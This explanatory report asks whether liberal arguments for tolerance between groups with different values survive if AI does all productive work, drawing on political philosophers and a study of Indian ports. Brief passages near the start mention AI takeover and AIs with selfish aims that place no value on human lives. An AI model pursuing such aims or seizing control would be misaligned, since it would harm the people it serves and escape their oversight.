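# Cooperation among groups with different values after AI replaces human labour

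## What would change if AI did all productive work?

Liberalism is a tradition in political thought, and the set of institutions that grew out of it, in which people have rights that neither their neighbours nor the state may override at will, including rights to own property, make contracts, speak, worship and vote. People in liberal countries disagree about God, sex, punishment and what makes a good life, but most of the time they do not fight about it. Part of the reason is that they benefit from trading with each other. A devout baker and an atheist electrician may each think the other badly mistaken, but they still need bread and wiring. *The technology of liberalism* argues that if people's boundaries and property are secure and they are protected from violence, mutually beneficial trade will provide for their welfare. The essay acknowledges that this depends on several assumptions.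 One that usually goes unstated is that most people have something to sell, which for most of them is their work.

Artificial intelligence could remove that assumption, and the pessimistic claim is that liberalism would stop working when it did. A commenter under *Applying right-wing frames to AGI geopolitics*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states it flatly. The goal of liberalism is to let people with vast differences in values trade peacefully instead of fighting, and this becomes impossible once AIs can do all the work without human labour. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can.)

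A group here means a state, community, company or movement whose members share values and can hold property together or apart. Groups have divergent values if their final aims would differ even if they agreed on all the facts. Today a group that despises another group's way of life still benefits from the work of its farmers, nurses and engineers, and would lose that work by driving them out. If machines already did everything those people do, the first group would lose no work if they left. They would still take up land and use electricity, which the first group could put to ends it cares about more. Their safety would then depend on whether the first group valued them for their own sake, which is the sort of question liberal societies have mostly managed to leave open.

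Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, defend nearly the opposite view. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a far future of advanced AI and space settlement, and that the usual arguments for both would mostly still hold or become stronger. They cite Marx, who saw downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital and predicted a crisis, but missed how liberal societies would respond. Their example of an unforeseeable response is that the coal miner of one century gave way to the ultrasound technician of the next. The comparison only partly applies to a world in which machines do all the work, because there would be no new jobs for people. Such a world could still have a welfare state, the other response they cite.

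A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. Writing about AIs and humans, the commenter points out that many social scientists consider war costlier and riskier than trade for well-informed parties who can negotiate, whatever their values. If that is right, pessimists still have to explain why a bargain would fail, and a difference in values is not enough to explain it.

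David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, convened a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025. He came away thinking that no one had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events that respects human interests, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

### What counts as full automation

Under full automation, AI and robots do all productive work more cheaply than people can. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this as the last of three stages. In the first, people use AI as a tool. In the second, machines completely take over some of the economy's essential tasks, and in the third they take over all of them. The last step matters more than the number of tasks involved would suggest, because as long as some essential task needs a person, automating other tasks can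 make an hour of that person's work more valuable, whereas once no essential task needs people, machines simply replace them.

The definition should include cost because an employer will keep a person on if the better machine is ten times the price. Forecasts differ in how they include it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* counts a system as AGI if it outperforms top professionals in non-physical occupations at up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. After AGI arrived by that standard, employers could still hire plumbers, because their work is physical, and accountants, where the AI cost nearly five times as much.

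Mass unemployment is different from full automation. A slump can put millions out of work without new technology, and automation can advance far while nearly everyone has a job. In the economic model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whose tasks AI takes over move to tasks it does not do and earn less, while workers whose skills complement AI see their pay rise faster than GDP. The model also assumes that making AI takes human labour, which would no longer be true under full automation. Even then, a person could find work by accepting a wage no higher than the cost of having a machine do it, so the problem would be low pay.

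Full automation does not require an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's wishes. Duvenaud argues in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people could lose power even if engineers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The LessWrong commenter treats the two dangers as one, and speaks of AIs with selfish aims that place no value on human lives. From here on, this report assumes that AI systems serve the groups that own them unless stated otherwise, so any threat to a group comes from other groups and their machines.

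Scarcity would not end either. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a society could ever have so much of everything that nobody needed to choose. People's wants might approach a limit without reaching it, so they would still prefer a little more of one thing to a little more of another. A growing population could also keep the average person's consumption modest, however large the total. Land, energy and computing power would still have prices, and groups could still quarrel over them.

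### How far automation has gone by late 2026

The world economy still needs human labour. Worldwide unemployment was 4.9 per cent in 2025 (UN Statistics Division, *Decent work and economic growth*), and the International Labour Organization projects about the same for 2026 (Lennon 2026, UN news service). But AI can do a growing share of desk work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will complete most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time at a minimally sufficient quality. These figures exclude physical work and all models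 released since the autumn of 2025.

Forecasts of when AI could do all human work differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, so human work might not end in 2027 even if that forecast is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the next few years would compress six years of AI progress into two, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 per cent. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises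 a large expert survey in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*. The two questions are so similar that a 69-year gap between the answers is a good reason not to rely on any single date.

### Where income would come from

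Most of a country's income is either labour income, which people receive for their work, or capital income. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) defines capital income as what the owners of assets such as land, machines, buildings or patents receive. Labour's share of world GDP fell from 53.0 per cent in 2015 to 52.6 per cent in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*. Labour income supported 3.6 billion workers and their families in 2025. In the United States, labour's share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The American figure covers only non-farm businesses, about three quarters of the economy, so it is not directly comparable with the global one.

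Neither number shows that full automation is approaching. At the worldwide pace of the past decade, labour's share of income would take about 1,300 years to reach zero, and economists trace the decline back to the 1980s, long before today's AI systems. Full automation would be a break from this trend, so the trend can't be used to predict whether it will happen.

Pay can rise while labour's share of output falls, because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by that share. If output per worker goes from 100 to 150 while the share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, the wage rises from 60 to 75. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, wages are highest at one particular labour share, which depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in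 the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages. The latest American data are consistent with this. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation and output per hour rose 2.1 per cent.

Average wages equal output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income, so when that share is close to zero, wages hold up only if output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. Under full automation, the cost of the machine also limits wages, because employers have no reason to pay a person more than that.

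People could still live on income from property, such as land, power stations, machines, data centres, patents, and shares in companies that own any of these. Some might keep selling services that customers want only from a human, such as a priest or a footballer, though it seems unlikely that billions of people could live that way. Capital income today goes mostly to people who are already wealthy. Everyone else would depend on transfers, and might have little bargaining power over them. Even owners would need someone to enforce their property rights. The Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, another interview with Duvenaud, discusses how those rights could erode.

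Whole countries could be in the same position as the worker without savings. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that large-scale escapes from poverty have tended to depend on trade that makes sense only where labour is cheap. Rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to poor ones. Once robots undercut its workers, a country with few minerals, little spare energy and no data centres would have to find something else to export.

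### Trades, promises and parking spaces

Whether groups could live peacefully on such terms depends on what they would still have to offer each other. Economists use the term "gains from trade" for what both sides get through exchange beyond what each could make alone. For example, a gardener with too many courgettes and a neighbour with too many eggs both eat better if they swap some.

Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Suppose Mara takes 30 minutes to cook a dinner and 60 to clean a flat, while her neighbour Jon takes 120 and 90. If each cooks one dinner and cleans one flat, Mara works for 90 minutes and Jon for 210. If Mara cooks both dinners and Jon cleans both flats, she works for 60 minutes and he works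 for 180. Each saves half an hour, even though Mara is faster at both jobs.

If Mara now has a robot that cleans a flat for a few pennies of electricity, she will pay Jon no more than that to clean it. He may still have a comparative advantage in something, but he cannot live on a few pennies a flat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about the whole labour market, where people may have no comparative advantage worth a subsistence wage. Comparative advantage keeps trade possible between very unequal parties, but it does not guarantee that the weaker one can earn a living.

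A commitment problem arises when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. For example, a tenant would repaint a shabby flat at her own expense if she could trust the landlord not to raise the rent. But he could charge more for the flat once it was painted, so she expects him to raise the rent and doesn't paint. Goldstein and Salib describe a political version, which they take from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. A rich elite facing revolt offers to share its wealth, but the poor expect the elite to stop sharing once the danger passes, so they revolt anyway.

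Dealings are zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two drivers want the last parking space. They are positive-sum when both sides can gain, as when two colleagues share a car to work and split the fuel cost. Much of the dispute about full automation is over which kind of dealings groups would have with each other. If nobody's work is worth buying and all that remains is a fixed stock of land, energy and matter, dealings between groups that each want as much as possible look largely zero-sum.

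Goldstein and Salib attribute to the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse the argument that no trade can help one side without hurting the other if both value each further unit of resources as much as the last and do not care when they get it. Goldstein and Salib reply that the stock of resources is not fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and together they would reach resources that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry away from both. These specialists would have to own laboratories, energy and machines, so a person with only labour to sell would have no part in the exchange.

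## Which liberal arguments for coexistence depend on people's work?

Liberals have given several reasons for tolerating one's neighbours, and only some depend on what the neighbours produce. A merchant may tolerate a heretic because he buys cloth from him. He may also do so because the last attempt to stamp out heresy ended in civil war, because he suspects the heretic could be right, or because he thinks the heretic has as much right to his faith as anyone else has to theirs. If machines wove all the cloth, the merchant would lose his commercial reason for tolerance, but he could still have the others.

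### Merchants, nations and driftwood

The best-known picture of trade making people tolerant comes from Voltaire's *On the Church of England* (1733). It describes the Exchange in London, where Jews, Muslims and Christians did business as if they shared a religion and called only bankrupts infidels. Presbyterians trusted Anabaptists there, and Anglicans accepted the promises of Quakers. Afterwards some went to synagogue and others went for a drink.

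Voltaire argues that each trader can gain by dealing with the others, and that to do so he needs to know whether they pay their debts, which he cannot learn from their religion. He therefore has a reason to deal honestly with people whose beliefs he thinks damnable, and to leave those beliefs out of their dealings. The argument does not require people to like one another, and Voltaire remarks that most of the sects' preachers detested one another. The traders did not have equal political rights either, since only Anglicans could hold public office, a rule that Voltaire says had converted a great many dissenters.

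Voltaire's argument requires each party to have something the other wants. The merchants on the Exchange traded things they owned, and they could go on doing so if machines made all the goods. The porters who carried those goods offered their work, which the merchants would no longer need under full automation. The merchants could then still have a reason to tolerate each other but no commercial reason to tolerate the porters.

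In Book 20 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu makes a similar claim about whole nations. Two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling, and all unions rest on mutual needs. He also thinks that commerce spreads knowledge of how other nations live, so people compare customs and lose some of their prejudices. This is the *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, thesis. Essential Scholars (2023) notes that, on Montesquieu's account, commerce also created occasions for new injustices through imperialism and colonialism. Wanting what other people produce can be a reason to conquer them as well as to trade with them.

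A fully automated nation would no longer need its trading partners if its own machines and resources could supply everything it used to import. People in different nations could still get to know each other through travel and reading, though they would have fewer occasions to meet if AI systems did the buying and selling. Montesquieu also did not think that trade made individuals generous. He writes that in countries where people care only about commerce, they do even small acts of humanity for money, and hospitality is rarer than among bandits. So people who trade with each other may not develop a kindness that lasts after the trade ends.

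The German philosopher Immanuel Kant expected commerce to push governments towards peace. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war and sooner or later takes hold in every state. Because money is perhaps the most dependable power a state has, he expects states to try to prevent wars even without a moral motive. He thought this made peace realistic enough for people to have a duty to work towards it, though not certain enough for anyone to predict.

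A footnote in the same text comes closer to the problem of full automation. No trees grow on the Arctic coasts, so the people there depended on driftwood carried down by rivers. Kant asks what would happen to them once the people upstream found better uses for the wood than letting it fall into the water. He answers that, if the two peoples are at peace, those living along the Ob, the Yenisei and the Lena will bring the wood north and trade it for animal products, which are plentiful in the Arctic seas.

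That answer works as long as the coast dwellers catch the animals. If the people upstream had machines that hunted more cheaply, they would no longer need the coast dwellers' hunting and would still have better uses for the wood. The coast dwellers might own the hunting grounds and charge for access, if the people upstream respected their ownership. Otherwise they would get wood only if the people upstream wanted them to have it. None of these three writers settles the separate question of whether trade has made groups with different beliefs more tolerant.

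### Peace because nobody can win

Voltaire also had a less cheerful explanation of English toleration. He writes that the fury of the sects ended with the civil wars, and that by the reign of Queen Anne religious zeal went no further than breaking the windows of a few chapels. On this account, each side would impose its religion if it could do so easily, but it settles for toleration because it has learned from years of fighting that the others are strong enough to make the attempt ruinous. Philosophers call such an arrangement a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps because it does not expect to win and would revise if power shifted.

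In France, the balance of power did shift. Henry IV granted toleration to French Protestants in the Edict of Nantes in 1598, after more than three decades of religious war. The crown took away the Protestants' fortified towns in the 1620s, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, when they could offer little armed resistance.

The number of sides matters too. Voltaire writes that one religion in England would bring a danger of tyranny and two would cut each other's throats, but that there are thirty and they live in peace. In the translation that the National Constitution Center reprints, the danger with one religion is that the government might become arbitrary, so people could still have reason to be afraid in a country without religious conflict. Voltaire does not explain why two religions would fight and thirty live in peace, but a plausible reason is that either of two large sects can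 hope to beat the other, while none of thirty can hope to beat all the rest.

Kant also preferred many rival states to a single world monarchy, which he thought would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He expected lasting peace to come from states balancing each other in lively competition. He reasoned similarly about individuals. Even a race of devils could organise a state, he wrote, if they were intelligent, because a good constitution would set their selfish inclinations against each other until they behaved in public as if they had none. But Kant's devils all need common laws for their own preservation, so a devil whom the others could not hurt would have no reason to join.

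Although none of this mentions work, groups have until now been hard to beat in large part because of the work their members did. Armies needed soldiers, and states needed farms and workshops to feed and arm them, so a sect with many poor members could hold out for years. Under full automation, military strength would come mostly from robots, factories and energy. A large group that owned none of these might be as easy to overrun as a small one, but two groups that both owned plenty of them could still hold each other off.

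Goldstein and Salib doubt that any single institution would dominate all the others. No institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. This is somewhat reassuring about the world as a whole, but less so for a minority inside a state, because the state usually has that kind of dominance over the minority already.

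### Being wrong, and not knowing enough

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill addresses majorities strong enough to suppress dissent. He argues that a majority that silences an opinion assumes its own view cannot be wrong. The silenced opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear their own view challenged come to hold it as a prejudice they cannot defend. Mill says much the same about ways of life, which he treats as experiments from which others can learn. He concludes that a majority that cares about being right should let dissenters speak and live as they choose, even if it could easily stop them.

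Mill's argument applies equally to a dissenter who has never worked. Whether it applies to groups with different values is less clear, since there may be no factual mistake that one group could correct in the other. The argument would then apply only if there are moral truths that one group has missed, or if one group has misunderstood what it wants.

Goldstein and Salib consider MacAskill's related worry that people would avoid learning moral truths that clashed with what they already wanted. They reply that isolation is dangerous. A visionary who retreats to the desert to keep his views pure may die there, and his views with him, while one who stays and preaches may come to agree with his listeners. But a desert is deadly mainly because food, water and medicine have to come from elsewhere. Full automation weakens this reply considerably, because a group whose machines supplied all of these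 could stay there for centuries without hearing any criticism.

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argues that no planner could gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns particular times and places. Prices let people respond to what others know without learning it themselves, but only if those others are free to act on their knowledge. A government that wants prosperity therefore has a reason to leave people free, including people whose aims it dislikes.

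Goldstein and Salib distinguish between combining information, which computers may come to do better than markets, and drawing it out of people. They doubt that AI could replace markets for the second task, because much of the information is tacit, meaning that workers and consumers cannot put it into words. Consumers reveal theirs by choosing among products at various prices. On a stronger view, which Hayek set out in 1968, the information does not exist until somebody faces a price and chooses.

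Full automation would make most of what workers know worthless. A mechanic's ability to hear that a bearing is about to fail is useful only until a cheap sensor can detect it better. Consumers would still know things about their own wants that no one else knew. However, a market responds to what people want only if they can pay for it. If a person with no money doesn't buy a house, that reveals very little about whether they want one. Hayek's argument therefore supports letting people spend their income as they like, but not guaranteeing them an income.

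### Fair terms between free and equal people

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted a reason for toleration that did not depend on who was stronger. *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the observation that free people who reason carefully still disagree about religion and morality, because the evidence is complicated and they have had different experiences. It adds that citizens are free and equal, and that society should be a fair system of cooperation between them. Rawls concludes from these premises that no group may use the state to impose its whole outlook on the others, and that the basic political rules must be ones that people with many different outlooks could reasonably accept.

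He hoped that such rules would win an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports them for moral reasons of its own. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasts this with the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Any toleration between them was a modus vivendi. If a group became strong enough to win, it would go back to persecution under a modus vivendi but keep tolerating the others under an overlapping consensus.

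Full automation could shift power in just this way. A factory owner who supported his neighbours' rights only because he needed their work would have no reason to go on doing so. One who supported them because he thought of his neighbours as equals would have no new reason to stop. Rawls believed that a modus vivendi could grow into a consensus, as people came to value rules that they had at first accepted reluctantly. If so, a great deal depends on how many people in today's liberal societies have made that change. It is hard to find out while they still need each other, because people of both kinds behave in much the same way. (Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas ask for less agreement than Rawls does, and would let communities live under rules of their own.)

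Work plays a part in Rawls's theory. He thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves and had no claim on public funds, because they were declining to do their share of the work. Under full automation there would be no work to share, so this objection would no longer apply. To simplify his theory, Rawls also assumes that all citizens are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life, and sets aside people who are too ill or disabled to take part. If cooperating meant producing, the simplified theory would apply to hardly anyone after full automation. But Rawls seems to have meant something broader. In 1963 he wrote that people owe justice to those who are capable of a sense of justice, and people keep that capability when they lose their jobs.

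### Do the strong owe justice to people with nothing to offer?

The philosopher David Hume thought that justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property and promising, exists because it is useful and binds people only where it is useful. In *Of Justice* (1751), he imagines conditions in which it would not be useful. If nature supplied everything people wanted, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would not need it. In a shipwreck or a famine, people may take what they need to survive. He thought justice applies between these extremes, where goods are scarce but not desperately so, and people are selfish but able to see the advantage of rules. Rawls later called these conditions the circumstances of justice.

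Full automation would undermine much of Hume's case for property, which is largely about work, even though it would not produce his world of plenty, because land and energy would still be scarce. He writes that nature provides little without work, but that people can extract a great deal by labour and industry, and should keep what they produce because this encourages them to produce it. He grants that equal shares would satisfy more wants, since satisfying a rich person's slight vanity can cost more than bread for many families. But he objects that differences in skill and industry would soon upset any equal division, and that holding the industrious back would make everybody poor. Neither point would matter much if machines did the producing. His other objection, that enforcing equality takes an authority so powerful that it would soon become a tyranny, does not depend on work.

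Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate. He thinks compassion would require people to treat them gently, but justice would not apply. The creatures could own no property and would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and only human compassion would protect them.

These creatures lack strength, but Hume does not say whether they can do useful work. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America tempted the Europeans to see those peoples as such creatures, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The colonists also forced many native people to work, so having valuable work to offer has never been enough to keep people safe. People with work to offer can threaten to withhold it, but slaveholders could punish the people they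 enslaved for doing so.

In a less familiar case from the same text, one closer to full automation, Hume supposes that each human being could survive and have children alone. He says such a solitary being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, and would put itself before everyone else whenever it could. He then describes how justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as people found it useful to deal with each other. A group whose machines can make everything it needs is in a position somewhat like that of the solitary being. If Hume was right about why justice spread, it might also shrink as groups find each other less useful.

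Compassion would remain, but it would be less reliable between groups with different values, because they would disagree about what gentle treatment is. A group that believed another's religion ruined children's lives might take the children away out of kindness. Hume thinks a weak group can sometimes gain rights from a stronger one. He writes that in many nations men had the strength to keep women without property, yet women were commonly able to break up the men's confederacy and share in the rights of society, which he attributes to charm and persuasion. Whether or not that explanation is right, a weak group does not need to overpower a strong one if it has enough friends inside it.

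In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to derive morality from rational self-interest. He argues that moral principles are the terms of cooperation that self-interested people would agree to. In his view, it is rational to keep to those terms even when cheating would bring a larger gain, because people will not cooperate with someone they expect to cheat. A person reliably disposed to keep agreements can therefore expect to do better overall than one who seeks the best outcome each time.

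Suppose Anna can harvest 10 sacks of grain on her own and Ben can harvest 4, while together they can harvest 20. Cooperation adds 6 sacks. Gauthier's rule for dividing such a gain would give each of them half, so Anna would end up with 13 sacks and Ben with 7. Now suppose Anna gets machines that harvest 100 sacks, and Ben can't help them harvest more. He can still harvest 4 on his own, so the two would have 104 sacks whether or not they worked together, and they would have no gain to make an agreement about.

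This does not yet entitle Anna to take Ben's 4 sacks. Gauthier adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that people may not better themselves by leaving others worse off than they would have been with no interaction. But Anna's self-interested reason to respect this condition is that others will not cooperate with her if she ignores it, so she loses that reason if she does not need their cooperation. Gauthier accepts that where people are neither roughly equal in ability nor able to complement each other, the stronger may do best by coercing the weaker, and that his theory gives them no reason to refrain. He also accepts that people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind.

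Many philosophers regard that as a reason to reject the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), people with cognitive disabilities have become a "limit case" for theories that base justice on a contract. Critics argue that if rights depended on contributing, babies who will never be able to work would have no rights. Since these babies do have rights, rights must depend on something else. Allen Buchanan (1990) calls the alternative subject-centred justice, because it bases people's claims on their own characteristics rather than on what others can get from them. Nussbaum's *Beyond the social contract* (2004) also rejects mutual advantage as the basis of justice, and starts from the dignity of each human being.

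Gauthier's defenders can reply that productive people love their disabled relatives and would insist on protecting them when making the agreement. That may be true today, but under full automation most of those productive people would have nothing to bargain with either.

Buchanan also argues that whether a person can contribute depends partly on how other people have organised the economy. Someone who cannot learn to read may be a good farmhand in a village without books but unemployable in a city of offices. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar idea in work on disability, that many of the difficulties disabled people face come from a mismatch between them and surroundings that others designed. An accountant replaced by AI is in the same position. She still has all her abilities, but other people have built an economy in which those abilities are not needed, and it would be strange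 for those people to say that they owe her nothing because she does not contribute. It does not follow that they must compensate her for every disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a disadvantage can have social causes without being unjust, and that much depends on the cost of correcting it and on the alternatives.

Buchanan and Nussbaum make a convincing case about what people owe each other, at least to anyone who thinks that babies have rights, but they do not show that a strong group would meet those obligations. Gauthier wanted a reason that would move people who care only about themselves, and an appeal to dignity does not give them one.

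The history of disability suggests that claims of this kind sometimes succeed. Societies long treated disabled people as moral inferiors and sent many to segregated institutions. American law now requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled employees unless doing so would impose an undue hardship. But the voters and legislators behind such laws lived in societies where most adults worked and anyone could become disabled. A small group of machine owners with little fear of ever becoming dependent might have less reason to support them.

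### How Goldstein and Salib test the case for liberalism

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib ask what conditions each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy requires, and whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or space settlement would violate them. The arguments for markets are that they gather information, allocate goods efficiently and encourage innovation. The arguments for democracy are that it improves decisions, gives leaders a reason to provide public goods, makes promises of redistribution credible, corrects errors, and helps people with different values to compromise.

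They conclude that most of the arguments survive. The claim that voters together know more than individuals becomes less important if technology makes individual predictions very accurate. The argument from error correction becomes stronger, because the future could go in many more directions than the past did and because a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy in place that whole time.

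They compare institutions and do not claim that liberal ones would produce the best possible world. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth half of the best possible future. A liberal society would certainly reach 45 per cent of the best possible future, while the coup is worth only 10 per cent on average. However, the example assumes that the liberal strategy is certain to succeed, which pessimists about full automation would deny. If failure is worth nothing in either case, the liberal strategy is still better as long as its chance of success is above about 22 per cent.

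Goldstein and Salib think compromise between groups with different values could become more important. The future may contain enhanced humans, digital copies of human minds and many kinds of AI, so there could be a wider range of aims to reconcile. New technologies could also make conflict more destructive. Democracies already have ways of handling such disagreements. Voting lets different groups influence decisions, legislatures can work out explicit compromises, and rights protect minorities.

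This is a good argument for wanting compromise, but it does not show that groups would agree to one. More destructive weapons make compromise attractive to both sides only if both sides have them. A group that could take what it wanted at little risk would see no benefit in compromising, however many kinds of mind there were. Goldstein and Salib think that markets promote welfare even when the people in them are selfish. But a market does little for people who have no money, so their case depends on voters being able to redistribute income once people no longer earn wages.

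Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy would need changes for this to work. AI systems are much cheaper to produce than human voters, and their makers can shape their preferences. If each AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that simply do what their owners want, or capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, and putting such rules in the constitution. In a podcast interview with Forethought, a research organisation, they also discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might no longer need any human support, in which case fair elections would matter little.

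The table shows what full automation would do to the premise of each argument.

| Argument | Premise it needs | Effect of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual gain between property owners (Voltaire, Kant) | Each side owns something that the other wants and cannot get as cheaply elsewhere | Weakens it, because machines can replace many imports but not land or energy |
| Mutual gain with people who have only their work to sell | Their work is worth buying at a wage they can live on | Removes it for nearly everyone |
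| Acquaintance through commerce (Montesquieu) | Trade brings people into contact with other ways of life | Weakens it, especially if AI systems do the trading |
| Stalemate | No side expects to win at an acceptable cost | Spares it between groups with strong automated forces, and removes it for groups without them |
| Fallibility (Mill) | People may be wrong, and dissenters can help them find out | Spares it, though a self-sufficient group can avoid criticism more easily |
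| Dispersed knowledge (Hayek) | Workers and consumers know things that no planner can gather | Weakens it, because only the consumers' knowledge keeps its value |
| Fairness (Rawls) | Citizens are free and equal, and support fair rules for moral reasons | Spares it, unless "cooperating" means producing |
| Usefulness of justice (Hume) | Property rules encourage industry, and people are strong enough to resist each other | Weakens it, and removes it where one side can neither produce nor resist |
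| Contract for mutual advantage (Gauthier) | Each party adds something to what the others could have without them | Removes it for people who have only their work to offer |
| Subject-centred justice (Buchanan, Nussbaum) | Being a person is enough to have a claim on others | Spares it |
| Compromise between groups with different values (Goldstein and Salib) | Each side would lose more by fighting than by giving way on some points | Spares it while both sides can do serious harm, and removes it once one side can win cheaply |

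## Has trade made groups with different beliefs more tolerant?

Voltaire's merchants did business with people whose religion they thought false, but this does not prove that trade made them tolerant. Merchants may have settled in London because it was already tolerant. To test whether trade creates tolerance, researchers need places where groups came to depend on each other, or stopped doing so, for reasons that had little to do with how well they got on. Studies of Indian ports, German cities and the western provinces of the Russian Empire come close to this. All three measure intolerance mainly by riots, killings and expulsions, so a town can count as tolerant even if its people despise each other and live under unequal laws.

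### Hindus and Muslims in the Indian Ocean ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. Much of the trade followed the pilgrimage to Mecca, which brought together the world's largest textile market. Only Muslims could attend. Muslims in Indian ports could take their Hindu neighbours' cloth and other goods to buyers whom Hindus could not reach. European competition had ended Muslim dominance of this shipping by the early eighteenth century.

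Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, asked whether the old ports remained more peaceful long afterwards. He identified 59 of them from travellers' accounts and gazetteers, and used newspaper and official reports to count Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950.

| Towns | Number | Average riots per town, 1850–1950 | Share with at least one riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 0.14 | 10% |
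| Natural harbours that did not become medieval ports | 53 | 0.93 | 17% |
| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 1.12 | 42% |

Many of the other towns were far inland and differed from the ports in other ways, so Jha adjusted for location, rivers, natural disasters and medieval history in the 248 towns with complete records. The ports still had fewer riots than similar towns, roughly a fifth as many, and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. From 1950 to 1995 they had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns. The ports were poorer than other towns on average and slightly more religiously mixed, so neither wealth nor a lack of religious mixing explains the difference.

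The averages overstate the difference between the ports and the other harbour towns. Only nine of those 53 towns had any riots, against six of the 59 ports, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The harbour towns' average is high because a single town had about 40 of their 49 riots, judging by the standard deviation that Jha reports. The gap becomes clearer once he adjusts for other differences between towns, so the finding depends a good deal on those adjustments.

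Jha also had to rule out that Muslim traders chose towns where people were already friendly. Medieval ships needed shelter from the monsoon, so he used inlets in the old coastline to predict which towns would become ports, assuming that an inlet does not itself make people peaceful. These estimates point the same way as his main results but are very imprecise. In one version, ports are 25 percentage points less likely to have had a riot, but the standard error is 54 points, so the result is compatible with no effect.

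Other comparisons fit his explanation better. Ports of the colonial period, when Muslims had lost their advantage, were no more peaceful than other towns. Thirteen medieval ports had silted up by 1901 and could no longer receive ships from overseas, but they were about 20 to 27 percentage points less likely to have had a riot in his full sample. Although thirteen towns is a small sample, continuing overseas trade is unlikely to explain why they were more peaceful.

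### Why some useful minorities were safer than others

Plenty of trading minorities have suffered violence, so Jha needed to explain why Muslims in these ports fared better. In his model, a town contains locals and outsiders, and the outsiders can move away more easily. If both groups sell the same thing, a strong local who attacks an outsider takes his property and may also frighten off a competitor. If the outsiders sell something that the locals need and cannot supply, driving them out makes it scarcer and more expensive. Groups with complementary skills or services therefore have a reason not to attack each other.

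This reason lasts only if the locals cannot take over the outsiders' part of the work. They can seize a workshop and, in time, learn a craft. A trading network is much harder to take over because it consists of relationships with people far away and becomes more valuable as more people join. Hindus could split an overland route into short stages and run each themselves, but they could not do this with most sea routes. The inland trading towns were somewhat more prone to riots than similar towns, as one would expect if Hindus and Muslims there were competing.

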